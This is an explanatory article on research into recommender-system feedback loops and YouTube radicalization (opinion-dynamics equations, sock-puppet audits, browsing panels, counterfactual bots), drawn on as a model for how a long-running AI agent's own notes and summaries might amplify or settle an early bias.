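# Recommender-system radicalization research as a model for feedback loops in AI agents

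## The recommender loop and the agent loop

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for a user, usually by predicting what the user will engage with. Recommender systems select the suggested videos on YouTube, the posts in a Facebook feed and the related products in an online shop. They base their predictions largely on the user's past behaviour, and their recommendations affect what the user does next. This creates a feedback loop, a process in which the output of one step becomes part of the input to the next. Since about 2018, researchers have disputed whether such loops push people toward extreme political views.

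AI agents may have a similar loop. An agent is a language model (a program that produces text by continuing the text so far) that works through many steps with tools such as a web browser, where each step depends on the record of earlier ones. An agent that runs for days chooses much of what it reads and acts on notes it wrote earlier. A small bias at the start of the run might grow, as critics of YouTube feared would happen with viewers, or it might fade. Recommender researchers have spent years studying the parts of such a loop, and their disagreements show how easily a finding about one part can be mistaken for a finding about the whole.

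### One pass through a recommender

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues at DeepMind, 2019) describes the loop with four quantities. At step t, the system shows the user a short list of items, a_t. The user's interest in each item, μ_t, is large and positive for things she likes and negative for things she dislikes. The system logs her response, c_t, which in the simplest case is a click or no click on each item. It then uses the log to update its internal model, θ_t, which predicts her responses, and picks the next list from the new predictions.

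A user watches one video about jogging, the system logs it and raises the predicted appeal of running videos, and the next list has more of them. If the user's interests were fixed, this loop would simply make the system better at predicting them. Jiang and colleagues also modeled how the recommendations, and the user's responses to them, may change her interests at the next step. In their simulation, the system served five items at a time. Clicking an item moved the user's interest in it by a small amount, and ignoring it moved her interest by the same amount in the opposite direction. They assumed this effect and did not measure it in people, and much of the later dispute is about how large it is in real life.

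The loop has five parts. *Selection* determines which inputs reach the person, largely through the system's ranking and the user's own searches and subscriptions. *Uptake* is the change in beliefs or behaviour that an input causes. *Carry-over* is whatever keeps a change in place after its cause has gone, such as a list of followed accounts or a habit. *Training* updates the system's predictions from the log. *Outside correction* is input that does not depend on the loop's state and pulls it back toward where it began, such as a colleague's objection to the viewer's new theory. The simulation by Jiang and colleagues includes only one user and one system, so no other person can supply this correction.

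### Four claims that travel together

People who worry about recommenders usually have one of four things in mind, and often all of them at once.

Eli Pariser introduced the term *filter bubble* in 2011. Jiang and colleagues use it only to mean narrow exposure, in which a recommender selects limited content for its user. A researcher can check for this in a log of what the user was shown, without knowing anything about the user.

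Jiang and colleagues use *echo chamber* to mean that repeated exposure reinforces a user's interest. They took the term from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who used it for overexposure to like-minded political opinion, and extended it to any kind of item. Because the term describes how users respond to what they see, an echo chamber and a filter bubble can each exist without the other. Jiang and colleagues argue that if exposure does increase a user's interest, that interest drifts to extremes even when the system recommends items at random, though slowly. In a filter bubble, someone who sees only chess for a week may instead get tired of it.

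A *rabbit hole* is a sequence of recommendations in which each is more extreme than the last. Checking for one requires a scale of extremity and a person or automated account to follow the recommendations, but it doesn't require measuring any viewer's beliefs.

*Radicalization* is a shift in a person's beliefs or conduct toward an extreme. It requires uptake and, to matter for long, carry-over. Logs of recommendations cannot establish that it happened, however alarming the recommended videos are.

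The research literature does not reliably distinguish between these. Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues (2024), in *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours*, reviewed 144 articles and found that writing about social media often uses "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" interchangeably. They also cite a count of at least twelve definitions of polarization. Their own taxonomy, meant to reduce this confusion, defines radicalization as "items or individual attributes going towards an extreme", which covers both the videos and the viewer. By that definition, a study that found increasingly extreme videos but no change in viewers would count as evidence of radicalization. They also treat echo chambers as a property of groups, while Jiang and colleagues treat them as a property of a single user, so two papers can disagree about echo chambers while measuring different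 things.

### How YouTube became the standard example

The public version of the claim dates from March 2018, when the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci published *YouTube, the Great Radicalizer* in the New York Times. Tufekci (2018) described watching Donald Trump's rallies to check some quotations, after which YouTube began to recommend and autoplay white supremacist rants and Holocaust denial. She opened another account, watched Hillary Clinton and Bernie Sanders, followed the recommendations, and arrived at left-leaning conspiracy theories. Videos about vegetarianism led to veganism, and jogging led to ultramarathons. She also cited Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer who had worked on the recommender, and a Wall Street Journal investigation he assisted, which found that YouTube recommended far-right or far-left videos to people who watched fairly mainstream news. She concluded that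 YouTube might be "one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". A day later, in Fortune, Morris (2018) called the exercise unscientific in *How YouTube Pushes Viewers Towards Extremism*, although the headline stated its conclusion as fact. That September, CJR's *YouTube’s secret life as an engine for right-wing radicalization* (2018) covered a report from the research institute Data & Society that described a deliberate attempt to radicalize users, which shifts some of the blame from the ranking to the people who make the videos. The Social Science Research Council's *All YouTube, Not Just the Algorithm, is a Far-Right Propaganda Machine*, an excerpt from an essay on Medium, criticizes a "constant drumbeat" in the media about the algorithm. YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 to reduce the spread of what it called borderline content, so results from 2018 and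 2020 describe different systems. Through 2020, academic teams published audits that reached different conclusions.

Most of what Tufekci reported is evidence of a rabbit hole. She saw what YouTube recommended to her accounts, and on the second account she let the recommender lead, which real viewers need not do. On the first, she watched the rallies for work, but a reporter checking quotations and a supporter enjoying the show would look the same in a viewing log. To explain how recommendations change people, she compared YouTube to a restaurant that serves ever more sugary, fatty food until "our tastes adjust". That is a claim about uptake, which she did not measure. She was fairly open about this, writing that good data to test her suspicion was hard to come by because Google was loath to share it with independent researchers.

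### One pass through an agent

An agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and manages the exchange between them. At each step, the model receives its context, which is text containing the task, the steps so far and any saved notes. It then outputs an action, such as running a search, opening a page, writing a note or editing a file. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the result to the context, so the next step starts from a longer record.

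An agent asked to find out why a website has become slow might guess that the database is at fault and search for slow database queries. It reads three results, all about databases, writes "probably the database" in its notes and changes a setting. When it reads the note and the record of the change an hour later, both look like evidence, although they rest only on the original guess and a search that assumed it. If the site is still slow after the change, that measurement is outside evidence against the guess, and a good agent will act on it.

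An agent's context is limited, and file contents, logs, tool replies and abandoned approaches can fill it long before the work is complete (alokrm, 2026, *When an AI agent runs out of context*). A common remedy is compaction, which replaces the long record with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue. Often the same model writes the summary, so it also selects which information about its earlier steps will be available in later ones.

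Some of these runs now have no fixed end. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) is a guide to agents that run indefinitely and decide how and when to act across many sessions. OpenAI's Dots, personal agents introduced in September 2026, keep working after the user closes the chat and carry their context between ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams, according to Keverenge's *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026). Memory is difficult for Anthropic's model Claude, according to *The components of agent memory* (Anthropic, 2026), because Claude has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. A process that Anthropic calls "dreaming" then organizes the memory and corrects mistakes. This counts as outside correction only if the process consults something beyond the agent's own records.

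The time horizon, a better-known figure from the AI evaluation organisation METR, does not measure how many passes an agent makes before something interrupts it, which is the number that matters for a feedback loop. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the horizon by how long a task takes a human expert, at a difficulty where the agent succeeds half the time. A time horizon of ten hours would therefore not mean that an agent runs for ten hours. Agents typically finish several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions, according to the same source. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

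People probably interrupt agent loops often. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues that benchmarks greatly overstate what agents can do. He calculates that, at 80% reliability, horizons projected from METR's measurements are 33 times what OpenAI sees in its internal work and 41 times what Google sees. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes agents that can carry out tasks worth a few days of a skilled researcher's time, but people direct them and judge which results to pursue. Each time a person steps in, the loop gets an outside correction. An unreliable agent may therefore have a shorter uninterrupted loop than a reliable one, at least where somebody is checking.

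### Who does what

The same five parts appear in both loops, with different parties responsible for them.

| Part | Recommender loop | Agent loop |
|---|---|---|
| Selection | The platform's system ranks items; the user clicks, searches and subscribes | The agent writes queries and picks pages; a search engine ranks the results |
| Uptake | The user, whose beliefs or habits may change | The agent, whose next outputs depend on what is in its context |
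| Carry-over | The user's memory; followed accounts and viewing history | The context, saved notes and altered files |
| Training | The platform updates its predictions from users' responses | The developer trains the model, usually between versions and not during a run |
| Outside correction | Friends, other media, a change of policy at the platform | A human reviewer, a source the agent did not choose, a test it did not write |

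In a recommender loop, the system and the viewer are separate and can disagree. When the system guesses wrong about a viewer, she ignores the video, and the system logs a miss. An agent can fill both roles. The same model writes the query, judges the results and decides what to put in the notes, so a bias in the model can skew each step in the same direction, with no second party to reject the results. An agent may also reread its own earlier sentences word for word, whereas a viewer's past choices affect how other people's videos are ranked for her.

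Other differences favour the agent. It usually has a task with some standard of success, unlike someone spending an evening on YouTube. It can also be reset in a way that a viewer can't. If someone deletes its notes, undoes its changes to files and starts a new session, the same model carries nothing over from the run. Agents also rarely work entirely alone. Keverenge reports that Dots use read-only tools for the background research they start unprompted, and that their users can watch the work and redirect it.

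An agent in both roles can still stabilize if enough of what it reads contradicts its first guess. Whether it does depends on the loop gain, the factor by which one pass through the loop multiplies a small deviation.

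## When a loop amplifies a small lean and when it settles

A feedback loop can return a person's leanings to her indefinitely and still leave her near where she began. To see why, place her opinion on one issue on a scale from −1 (fully against) to 1 (fully in favour), with 0 as neutral, and call her opinion at step t x(t). In a simple model, her next opinion is a weighted average of three things:

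x(t+1) = a·x(0) + b·x(t) + c·u(t)

Here x(0) is her starting opinion, x(t) is her current one, and u(t) is the slant of what she sees at step t, on the same scale. The weights a, b and c are zero or more and add up to 1. The weight a is the strength of the pull back to her original view, so it plays the part of outside correction, while b is carry-over and c is uptake. Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, used this equation to model someone who reads a news aggregator. They justify the averaging with experiments in which people's opinions moved closer together after a discussion. That evidence supports the form of the equation but doesn't establish the weights.

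Selection closes the loop. Suppose the recommender serves material in proportion to her current opinion, so that u(t) = k·x(t). If k is 1, the feed has exactly her slant. If k is 1.5, it is half as slanted again, and if k is 0 it is balanced whatever she thinks. Putting this into the equation gives:

x(t+1) = a·x(0) + (b + c·k)·x(t)

The loop gain is b + c·k. If one odd evening of videos moves her opinion by 0.1, then (b + c·k) × 0.1 of that shift is left a step later, and the same fraction of the remainder survives each step after that. The shift dies away if the gain is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. When the gain is below 1, setting x(t+1) equal to x(t) gives the opinion at which she comes to rest:

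resting point = a·x(0) / (1 − b − c·k)

### Working the numbers

With a = 0.1, b = 0.8, c = 0.1 and k = 1.5, the gain is 0.95 and the resting point is twice x(0). A user who starts at 0.1, barely in favour, moves to 0.105 after one step and about 0.11 after two. After 14 steps she is roughly halfway to her resting point of 0.2, which she never passes. The loop amplifies her initial lean up to that limit, even though its gain is below 1.

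If the original opinion no longer has any pull (a = 0, b = 0.9) and c and k stay the same, the gain is 1.05. Her lean grows by 5% a step and is about 11 times as large after 50 steps.

| a | b | c | k | Loop gain | What happens to the lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.80 | Settles at half its starting value |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.90 | Stays at its starting value |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.95 | Settles at twice its starting value |
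| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.99 | Settles at ten times its starting value |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2 | 1.00 | Rises by a tenth of its starting value every step |
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.05 | Grows 5% a step |

Because the weights add up to 1, the gain is above 1 only when c·(k − 1) is greater than a. A feed that mirrors the user therefore can't move her, however impressionable she is. If nothing pulls her back, any feed even slightly more slanted than she is will eventually move her a long way. The outcome is also sensitive to k near the threshold. In the table, raising k from 1.5 to 1.9 turns a doubling into a tenfold increase, so a small error in measuring k could lead to a large error in predicting where the user ends up.

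These numbers are only illustrative, and real opinions have limits. In the last row, a user who started at 0.1 would pass the end of the scale at step 48, which is impossible. A feed also can't be more than wholly one-sided, so k has to fall as her opinion nears the extreme. In practice, runaway growth would leave her opinion stuck near one end of the scale.

### A recommender that learns from clicks

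Rossi and colleagues built such a limit into their model. Each article is either fully in favour (+1) or fully against (−1). The recommender has no data on the user's opinion, so it counts her clicks and usually shows the position with the higher click rate. With a small probability, ε, it shows the other one. The user is more likely to click on articles she agrees with, but every headline shifts her opinion whether she clicks or not. Rossi and colleagues chose this so that her biased clicking could affect her only through what the recommender showed her next.

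Opinions settle in this model too, usually at a more extreme point than where they began. In one set-up the user starts at 0.3, her original view and the articles each have a weight of 0.15, and ε is 0.05. If the recommender fixes on favourable articles, the formula Rossi and colleagues derived gives her a long-run average opinion of 0.6. If early chance clicks lead it to fix on unfavourable ones, her average is −0.3, on the other side of the issue. Their simulations produced both outcomes from the same starting opinion. By the same formula, only users who begin beyond 0.9 in either direction are safe from such a reversal.

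Showing the less successful position more often is a form of exploration, in which a recommender tries options other than the one that has worked best so far. This weakens the effect but reduces clicks. Raising ε from 0.05 to 0.25 moves this user's favourable resting point from 0.6 to 0.4, and the share of recommendations she clicks falls from 77% to 60%. With ε at 0.5, the feed shows the two positions with equal probability, and she rests at 0.15 on average. That is closer to neutral than where she started, so a random feed changes her as well.

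How much a recommender explores can also determine whether a user's initial tastes affect where she ends up. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2024), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, modeled a user whose tastes shift toward whatever the system recommends. If the system explores enough, she reaches the same resting point whatever she liked at first. If it repeats past successes beyond a critical rate, several resting points can exist, and her initial tastes determine which one she reaches. In their example, three simulated users with different tastes converged on a single point, but they ended up at different points when the setting that controls repetition was raised by a seventh. However, a recommender that only explores draws everyone's tastes to the average of the catalogue.

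Starting positions affect whole populations too. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) simulated many users and found that populations that began neutral were more prone to polarize, while those that began polarized did not polarize further. Adding viral content reduced polarization. This fits the equation, because a video shown to everyone depends less on any one viewer's lean, which lowers k.

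### When interests have no resting point

In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, nothing pulls the user's interest in an item back to where it began. They call the result degeneracy and define it by the distance between the user's current and original interests, each represented as a list of one number per item. The interests are *weakly degenerate* if this distance exceeds every bound at some point, even if it shrinks again in between. They are *strongly degenerate* if, for every bound, the distance eventually exceeds it and stays above it.

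Jiang and colleagues then proved which conditions are enough to cause each kind of degeneracy for an item that the system never stops serving. Weak degeneracy occurs if there is some level of interest above which the user's interest always has a chance of rising further and below which it always has a chance of falling, as long as these chances don't jump abruptly. These conditions are easy to meet. A number that goes up or down by 1 on the toss of a fair coin meets them, even though it involves no feedback.

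Strong degeneracy also requires that each step have a maximum size and that, once her interest is far enough from zero, it move outward by at least some fixed amount per step on average. Reinforcement produces this outward drift. The pull in the equation above acts in the opposite direction, drawing her opinion back toward its resting point more strongly the further it has strayed.

An appendix to the same paper covers a simpler case, where the next level of interest is a fixed multiple of the current one plus a constant. Interest settles if the multiplier, which is the loop gain, is between −1 and 1, and grows exponentially if it is above 1. Whether interest settles or grows depends on the user, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that where a user's interests degenerate, the recommender can only speed this up or slow it down.

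One simulation compared five recommender systems on 100 items over 5,000 steps to test how much the choice of recommender matters. The user's interests degenerated fastest with a system that was told which items would change her interest most quickly, followed by one that was given her exact current interests. Two standard learning algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB (upper confidence bound), were slower because they had to explore to learn. Random recommendations were slowest, and they caused drift only because the set of items was fixed, so each item was shown repeatedly.

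A little exploration can make degeneration faster. When Jiang and colleagues added a small amount of noise to the system that had access to the user's interests, degeneration sped up because the system found items that reinforced themselves faster than the ones it had been serving. It slowed down only as they added more noise.

The other remedy they tried was a growing pool of items. In a fixed pool, at least one item must come up infinitely often. If the pool grows in proportion to time, a system can cap how often it shows each item, which prevents degeneration. Over 10,000 steps, random recommendations stopped the drift, and UCB very nearly did, even when the pool grew only with the square root of time. Thompson sampling needed growth in proportion to time. The two systems with perfect knowledge degenerated at every growth rate because nothing made them try new items.

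An "item" in this model can be a category as well as a single video. If what matters is a viewer's interest in a topic such as immigration, the pool of items hardly grows even though people upload new videos constantly, so we can't conclude from the uploads that YouTube is safe. The model lets interest rise without limit, but Jiang and colleagues show that their theorems also hold on a bounded scale, where degeneracy means getting arbitrarily close to one end.

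### Users who stop clicking

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, reached a more hopeful result from the same equation Rossi and colleagues used. In their model, users notice that the feed is changing them and can ignore it. The equation stays the same when a user clicks, but when she doesn't, the c·u(t) term disappears and a and b scale up so that they add to 1.

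In the main example, a user starts fully against something (−1) while the platform keeps recommending material fully in favour of it (+1), with a = 0.25, b = 0.2 and c = 0.55. If she clicks on everything, she settles at 0.375, moderately in favour. If she halves her clicking in each block of eight steps, she soon clicks on nothing and her opinion returns to −1. A third user cuts back only when she finds at the end of a block that she has drifted too far. With a tolerance of 0.1, she keeps using the platform and finishes each block within 0.1 of her original opinion, though she drifts further than that partway through.

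She returns to her original opinion because Mollabagher and Naghizadeh assume that a is large. With their weights, her distance from that opinion shrinks by more than half at every step without a click. With a = 0, the same formula would leave her wherever she was when she stopped clicking. They defend the assumption by citing hedonic adaptation, the idea that people drift back to a baseline after a temporary change. Whether political opinions behave this way is an empirical question, and they chose their weights to make the illustration clear. Their proofs also cover only a platform that repeats one recommendation whatever the user does, so they show what happens in a loop with uptake and a strong pull back to the original opinion, but no selection.

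*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025), by the same two researchers, adds friends to the model. If the feed would otherwise push the user past her tolerance, her probability of clicking falls to zero, so she eventually ignores the platform. Her opinion still doesn't return fully to where it started, because friends who all watch the same feed are a poor source of outside correction. They keep clicking, their opinions shift, and they influence her, so she settles somewhere between her starting opinion and their new ones.

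### Why these models cannot supply the size of uptake

In Jiang and colleagues' model, interests can keep moving away from their starting point, while in Mollabagher and Naghizadeh's, opinions move back toward theirs. The results differ because the researchers made different assumptions about people, and neither group measured whether its assumptions were right. Whether exposure increases or decreases interest is also an assumption. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) cites research suggesting that people quickly get bored with very similar recommendations, which makes the feedback negative, so more exposure leads to less interest.

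Starting from real data doesn't solve this by itself. In *Echo Chambers in Collaborative Filtering Based Recommendation Systems*, Noordeh, Levin and colleagues (2020) trained a recommender on real film ratings from the MovieLens dataset and then simulated people using it. The variety of recommended films fell from 6.75 to 6.30 on their measure after ten rounds of 100 films each. They call the effect profound, and it is statistically very clear, but it is a drop of about 7% after a thousand films. They also assumed that every user accepts every recommendation and gives it exactly the rating the system predicted. The simulation therefore lacks the most ordinary kind of correction, a viewer disliking a film that the system expected her to enjoy.

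Such simulations are also fragile. In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) compared four simulations of filter bubbles. Two traced filter bubbles to the algorithm and two to users' own preferences, but they differed in so many definitions and rules that nobody could tell why their results conflicted. When Winecoff and colleagues replicated one of them, they at first paired similar users by their true tastes, while the original had used the system's estimate of those tastes. This changed one line out of hundreds and reversed some of the conclusions about which systems make users' behaviour more alike. They still see value in simulation. It can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a pattern, but measurement is needed to show that the mechanism is strong enough to matter in real life.

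Suppose a researcher observes that users end up with twice the lean they began with. The weights in the first worked example would produce this result, but so would a = 0.02, b = 0.97, c = 0.01 and k = 2, where uptake is only a tenth as large. The two sets of values differ in speed, since a user takes about 14 steps to get halfway with the first and about 69 with the second. But a step in the equation could be a video, a day or a year, so the researcher can't use speed to tell them apart without first tying the steps to real time.

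Population surveys may miss the change altogether. *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (2023) reports simulations, using the same family of equations, in which individuals' opinions sometimes moved a great deal while the overall distribution stayed almost the same, because people had in effect swapped positions.

Attempts to fit models of opinion change to real surveys have gone badly so far. *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models* (2026) tests several models on the European Social Survey. They did well on simulated data but failed to predict later years of the real survey. During fitting, most of them learned to "freeze", predicting each year by copying the year before. In the equation above, this means b = 1, which leaves no weight for the original opinion or the feed.

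Measuring c for people therefore requires experiments that change what they see. For an agent, a is roughly the influence of its original instructions, which the scaffold can put back into the context at every step. k is how much more slanted the agent's search results are than its current guess. An agent's c should be easier to measure than a person's, because a researcher can restart the same agent from the same point with different reading material and compare what it does next.

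## What recommenders show: audits and browsing records

In the opinion equation, k is the easiest quantity for outsiders to measure. It compares the slant of the feed with the slant of the user, so a researcher can estimate it from what a platform recommends to accounts with known histories, without asking anyone what they believe. Most of this work is about YouTube, and its conclusions have shifted. *Systematic review*, a survey of the early research, found seven studies of whether YouTube's recommendations lead to extremist content. Six of them implicated the recommender, but most later studies of real users did not.

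Changes YouTube made in 2019 may account for some of the shift. The company claims they cut watch time for borderline content and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70%. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues point out in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (2024) that nobody can rerun the old system to see what difference the changes made. Differences in research methods probably explain much of the rest of the shift.

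### What each design can identify

In a sock-puppet audit, automated accounts follow a fixed viewing rule and record what the platform recommends. The researcher knows everything each account has watched, so any difference between two accounts' recommendations comes from their histories or chance. But the rule may not match how any real person watches videos.

A browsing panel has the opposite problem. Volunteers let software record what they do online, so researchers can see what real people watched and often which page they came from, but not what they would have watched if the platform had recommended something else.

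Hosseinmardi and colleagues argue that neither design compares what people watch when they follow recommendations with what the same people would have watched otherwise. If someone who clicks only on recommendations ends up watching a lot of partisan video, that doesn't show the recommender is responsible, because the same person might have watched something just as partisan without the recommendations. The researchers' solution is the counterfactual bot, an automated account that copies a real user's history and then follows recommendations, so that its path can be compared with the user's.

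| Design | Who picks the next video | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sock-puppet audit | A fixed rule | What the platform offers an account with a given history | Whether people have such histories, or accept such offers |
| Browsing panel | A real person | What people watch and how they reach it | What they would have watched with other recommendations |
| Real accounts under a fixed rule | A rule, on a person's own account | What the platform offers to real histories | Where people would go over months of free choice |
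| Counterfactual bot | The recorded user for one copy, a rule for the others | How the user's path differs from one that follows recommendations | Whether earlier recommendations shaped the user |

None of these designs measures uptake.

### 100,000 sock puppets

In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) trained 100,000 sock puppets in five political categories, from very left to very right. Each puppet watched 100 videos from its category for 30 seconds each. They scored a video's slant from −1 to 1 by counting how many well-known left-wing and right-wing accounts were followed by the Twitter users who had shared it. They submitted the paper in August 2022, so most of the data probably describe YouTube before then.

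The homepage matched the puppets' politics fairly closely. The first recommendation was very right for 65.5% of very-right puppets and very left for 58.0% of very-left ones. Across all eight videos visible without scrolling, the shares fell to 48.0% and 33.6%. The first recommendation was also right or very right for 16% of very-left puppets, and left or very left for 8% of very-right ones.

Haroon and colleagues also fitted a line relating the slant of the recommended videos to the slant of the training videos. Its slope was 0.58 for the first slot and 0.36 for all eight. If an account's viewing stands in for its user's opinion, this slope is a rough estimate of k, and it is well below 1, too low for runaway growth. But k is higher for a person who clicks only on the most slanted of the eight videos, and the puppets' training videos were more uniform in slant than most people's viewing.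 The feed also leaned right for puppets trained on centrist videos. The first video recommended to them was right or very right 44% of the time and centrist 30% of the time.

Each puppet then followed "up next" recommendations for 20 steps, and here the three measures in the paper's title came apart.

For very-right puppets, the share of very-right recommendations was 37% higher at the end of the trail than at the start. Very-left puppets saw no comparable rise in very-left videos. Haroon and colleagues also tracked recommendations to problematic channels, which they identified from existing lists of conspiratorial, white-identitarian and similar channels. These rose from 1.2% of all recommendations at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, then declined, perhaps only because the lists covered fewer of the channels that appeared deep in the trail. On average, 36.1% of puppets were shown at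 least one such recommendation. The mean slant barely changed, going from 0.77 to 0.79 for very-right puppets and from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left ones.

These results are compatible. The extremity figure is an average over only the videos in the puppet's own category, so a feed could fill up with very-right videos without changing it. Slant also depends on who shares a video, and a conspiracy channel needn't score higher than an ordinary campaign advert. At most 2.5% of recommendations went to problematic channels, but 36.1% of accounts received at least one of them, because each puppet received roughly 80 recommendations along the trail.

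The very-right share peaked at the first step, at 1.7 times its starting level, and had fallen to about 1.4 times that level by the twentieth. If a feedback loop were compounding a small lean, the share would rise slowly at first and then faster.

In Iyer's *New Study Suggests Right-Wing Bias in YouTube Recommendation Algorithm* (2023), Manoel Horta Ribeiro, who has run similar audits, praised the study's scale but urged caution because the puppets had no real histories and watched whatever came next. Haroon and colleagues make a similar point, saying that their audit describes what would happen if users followed the recommendations.

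### Who watched extremist channels in 2020

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, studied people who chose what to watch. From July to December 2020, 1,181 Americans used a browser extension that logged their browsing and saved the recommendations on each YouTube video page they opened. The researchers weighted the results to resemble the US adult population.

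Only 6.1% of participants watched any video from an extremist channel, compared with 15.4% for "alternative" channels and 43.5% for mainstream news channels. 0.6% of participants, the equivalent of about seven people, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. Because so few people were involved, the 0.6% estimate is imprecise, and its confidence interval runs up to 4.6%. Among those who watched any extremist video, the median viewing time was 0.6 minutes a week, but a few heavy viewers raised the mean to 8.1 minutes.

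Mainstream news viewing is also concentrated, with 3.8% of participants accounting for 80% of the views. But the concentration of extremist viewing is a particular problem for researchers, who can learn almost nothing about those seven people from an average over a thousand.

The heavy viewers mostly looked for this material themselves. People who subscribed to at least one extremist channel accounted for 84.7% of extremist-channel views. They watched these channels for an average of 14.6 minutes a week, compared with about two seconds for viewers without such a subscription. Of the visits to extremist videos, 46.6% came from outside YouTube. This was only slightly more than the 41.7% for mainstream news, but 9.3% of extremist views followed a visit to an alternative social network such as Gab or 4chan. Participants' self-reported hostile sexism in a 2018 survey predicted time spent on both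 alternative and extremist channels.

Chen and colleagues then counted rabbit holes, using four conditions in sequence:

| Condition added | Share of video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The video came from a more extreme type of channel than the last one | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The participant did not subscribe to that channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
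| The participant did not subscribe to any channel of that type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

About 0.01% of visits met all four criteria. Visits that also ended at an extremist channel made up 0.002% of the total and involved 1.0% of participants.

The last two conditions are strict enough to miss the effects of earlier recommendations. A subscription is a form of carry-over, and it also affects selection, because YouTube recommends more from channels like the ones a user follows. If a recommendation in 2017 led someone to an extremist channel and she subscribed, everything she watched there in 2020 counts as her own choice. Chen and colleagues call their figures a lower bound and note that susceptible people may have been radicalized before the 2019 changes. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, which is mainly about experiments on attitudes,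 also notes that subscription data can't rule out a first exposure through recommendations.

The same gap affects the main panel study of the earlier period. In *Examining the Consumption of Radical Content on YouTube*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2021) used browsing records from 2016 to 2019 and found no evidence that recommendations systematically caused people to watch far-right videos. They argued, among other things, that if the recommender radicalized people, there should be more radical viewing on YouTube than elsewhere. Instead, according to the University of Pennsylvania's summary of the same title, people's tastes on and off the platform were strongly correlated. That could be because viewers brought their tastes to YouTube, but it could also be because some acquired them there and took them to other sites.

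### Real accounts under a fixed rule

Brown, Bisbee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Echo Chambers, Rabbit Holes, and Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, combined users' real account histories with controlled clicking. They recruited 1,639 American users, who logged into their own accounts and started from one of 24 assigned videos. Some then clicked on whichever recommendation interested them most, while others followed a rule, such as always taking the second recommendation. The data are from the fall of 2020.

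Republicans got somewhat more conservative recommendations than other participants, but only when people chose videos for themselves. The difference disappeared under the fixed rules, so the mild echo chamber came mostly from users' choices. The slant of the current video strongly predicted the slant of the next recommendations, and the influence of earlier videos faded so quickly that only the last two videos mattered much. Brown and colleagues call this a "content rabbit hole", which is weaker than the rabbit hole defined earlier because the videos don't have to become more extreme.

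Over a session, the range of recommendations narrowed and their average moved toward moderately conservative videos, whatever the user's politics. In the equation's terms, this resembles a loop with one resting point for everybody, slightly to the right of centre. The result helps reconcile the audits that found a right-wing bias with those that found moderation, because a pull toward moderately conservative videos makes a liberal's feed more conservative and a far-right viewer's feed milder.

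Averages can hide individual cases, so the team also looked at individual users. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*, an earlier account of the project, covers 527 users who followed a fixed rule for 20 steps. Fourteen of them (about 3%) ended up with recommendations that were both very narrow and more extreme than 95% of all recommendations in the study. That threshold is relative, so some recommendations would pass it even on a platform with only mild content. Still, 3% of YouTube's users would be a lot of people. A single session can't show whether the 14 users would have kept getting such recommendations.

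### Copying a user, then following the recommender

The counterfactual bots of Hosseinmardi and colleagues come closest to isolating the recommender's contribution. The researchers took the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans from October 2021 to December 2022 and extracted 24,871 histories, each a run of exactly 120 YouTube videos. About 66% of these histories were almost entirely centrist, and only 1.12% were mostly far-right. For the experiment, the researchers chose 32 centrist histories and 93 far-right ones, deliberately over-representing the heavy viewers an ordinary sample would miss.

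In early 2023, they assigned four logged-in bots to each history. All four began by watching the first 60 videos the real user had watched, in the same order, so YouTube had the same evidence about each bot. The control bot then watched the next 60 videos in the user's history, while the second always took the top recommendation in the sidebar, the third picked at random from the top 30 in the sidebar, and the fourth picked at random from the top 15 on the homepage.

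Hosseinmardi and colleagues then defined preference as a subtraction:

preference = partisanship of the user's path − partisanship of the algorithm's path

As an invented example, suppose the user's last 60 videos average 0.18 on the study's scale and the sidebar bot's average 0.06. Preference is the difference, 0.12. A positive value means the user went further than the recommendations would have taken her.

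The value was positive for all three rules. The baseline gap in the regression was 0.029 for the top sidebar video, 0.016 for a random sidebar video and 0.047 for the homepage. The standard deviation across videos was 0.08, so these gaps are between a fifth and three-fifths of an SD. Each far-right video in the shared history widened the gap by 0.002 or 0.003, so 30 of them added roughly another SD. For centrist users, the paths hardly differed. The gap also didn't change over the 60 steps, so there was no sign that a small deviation grew over time. A supplementary run with far-left viewers gave similar results.

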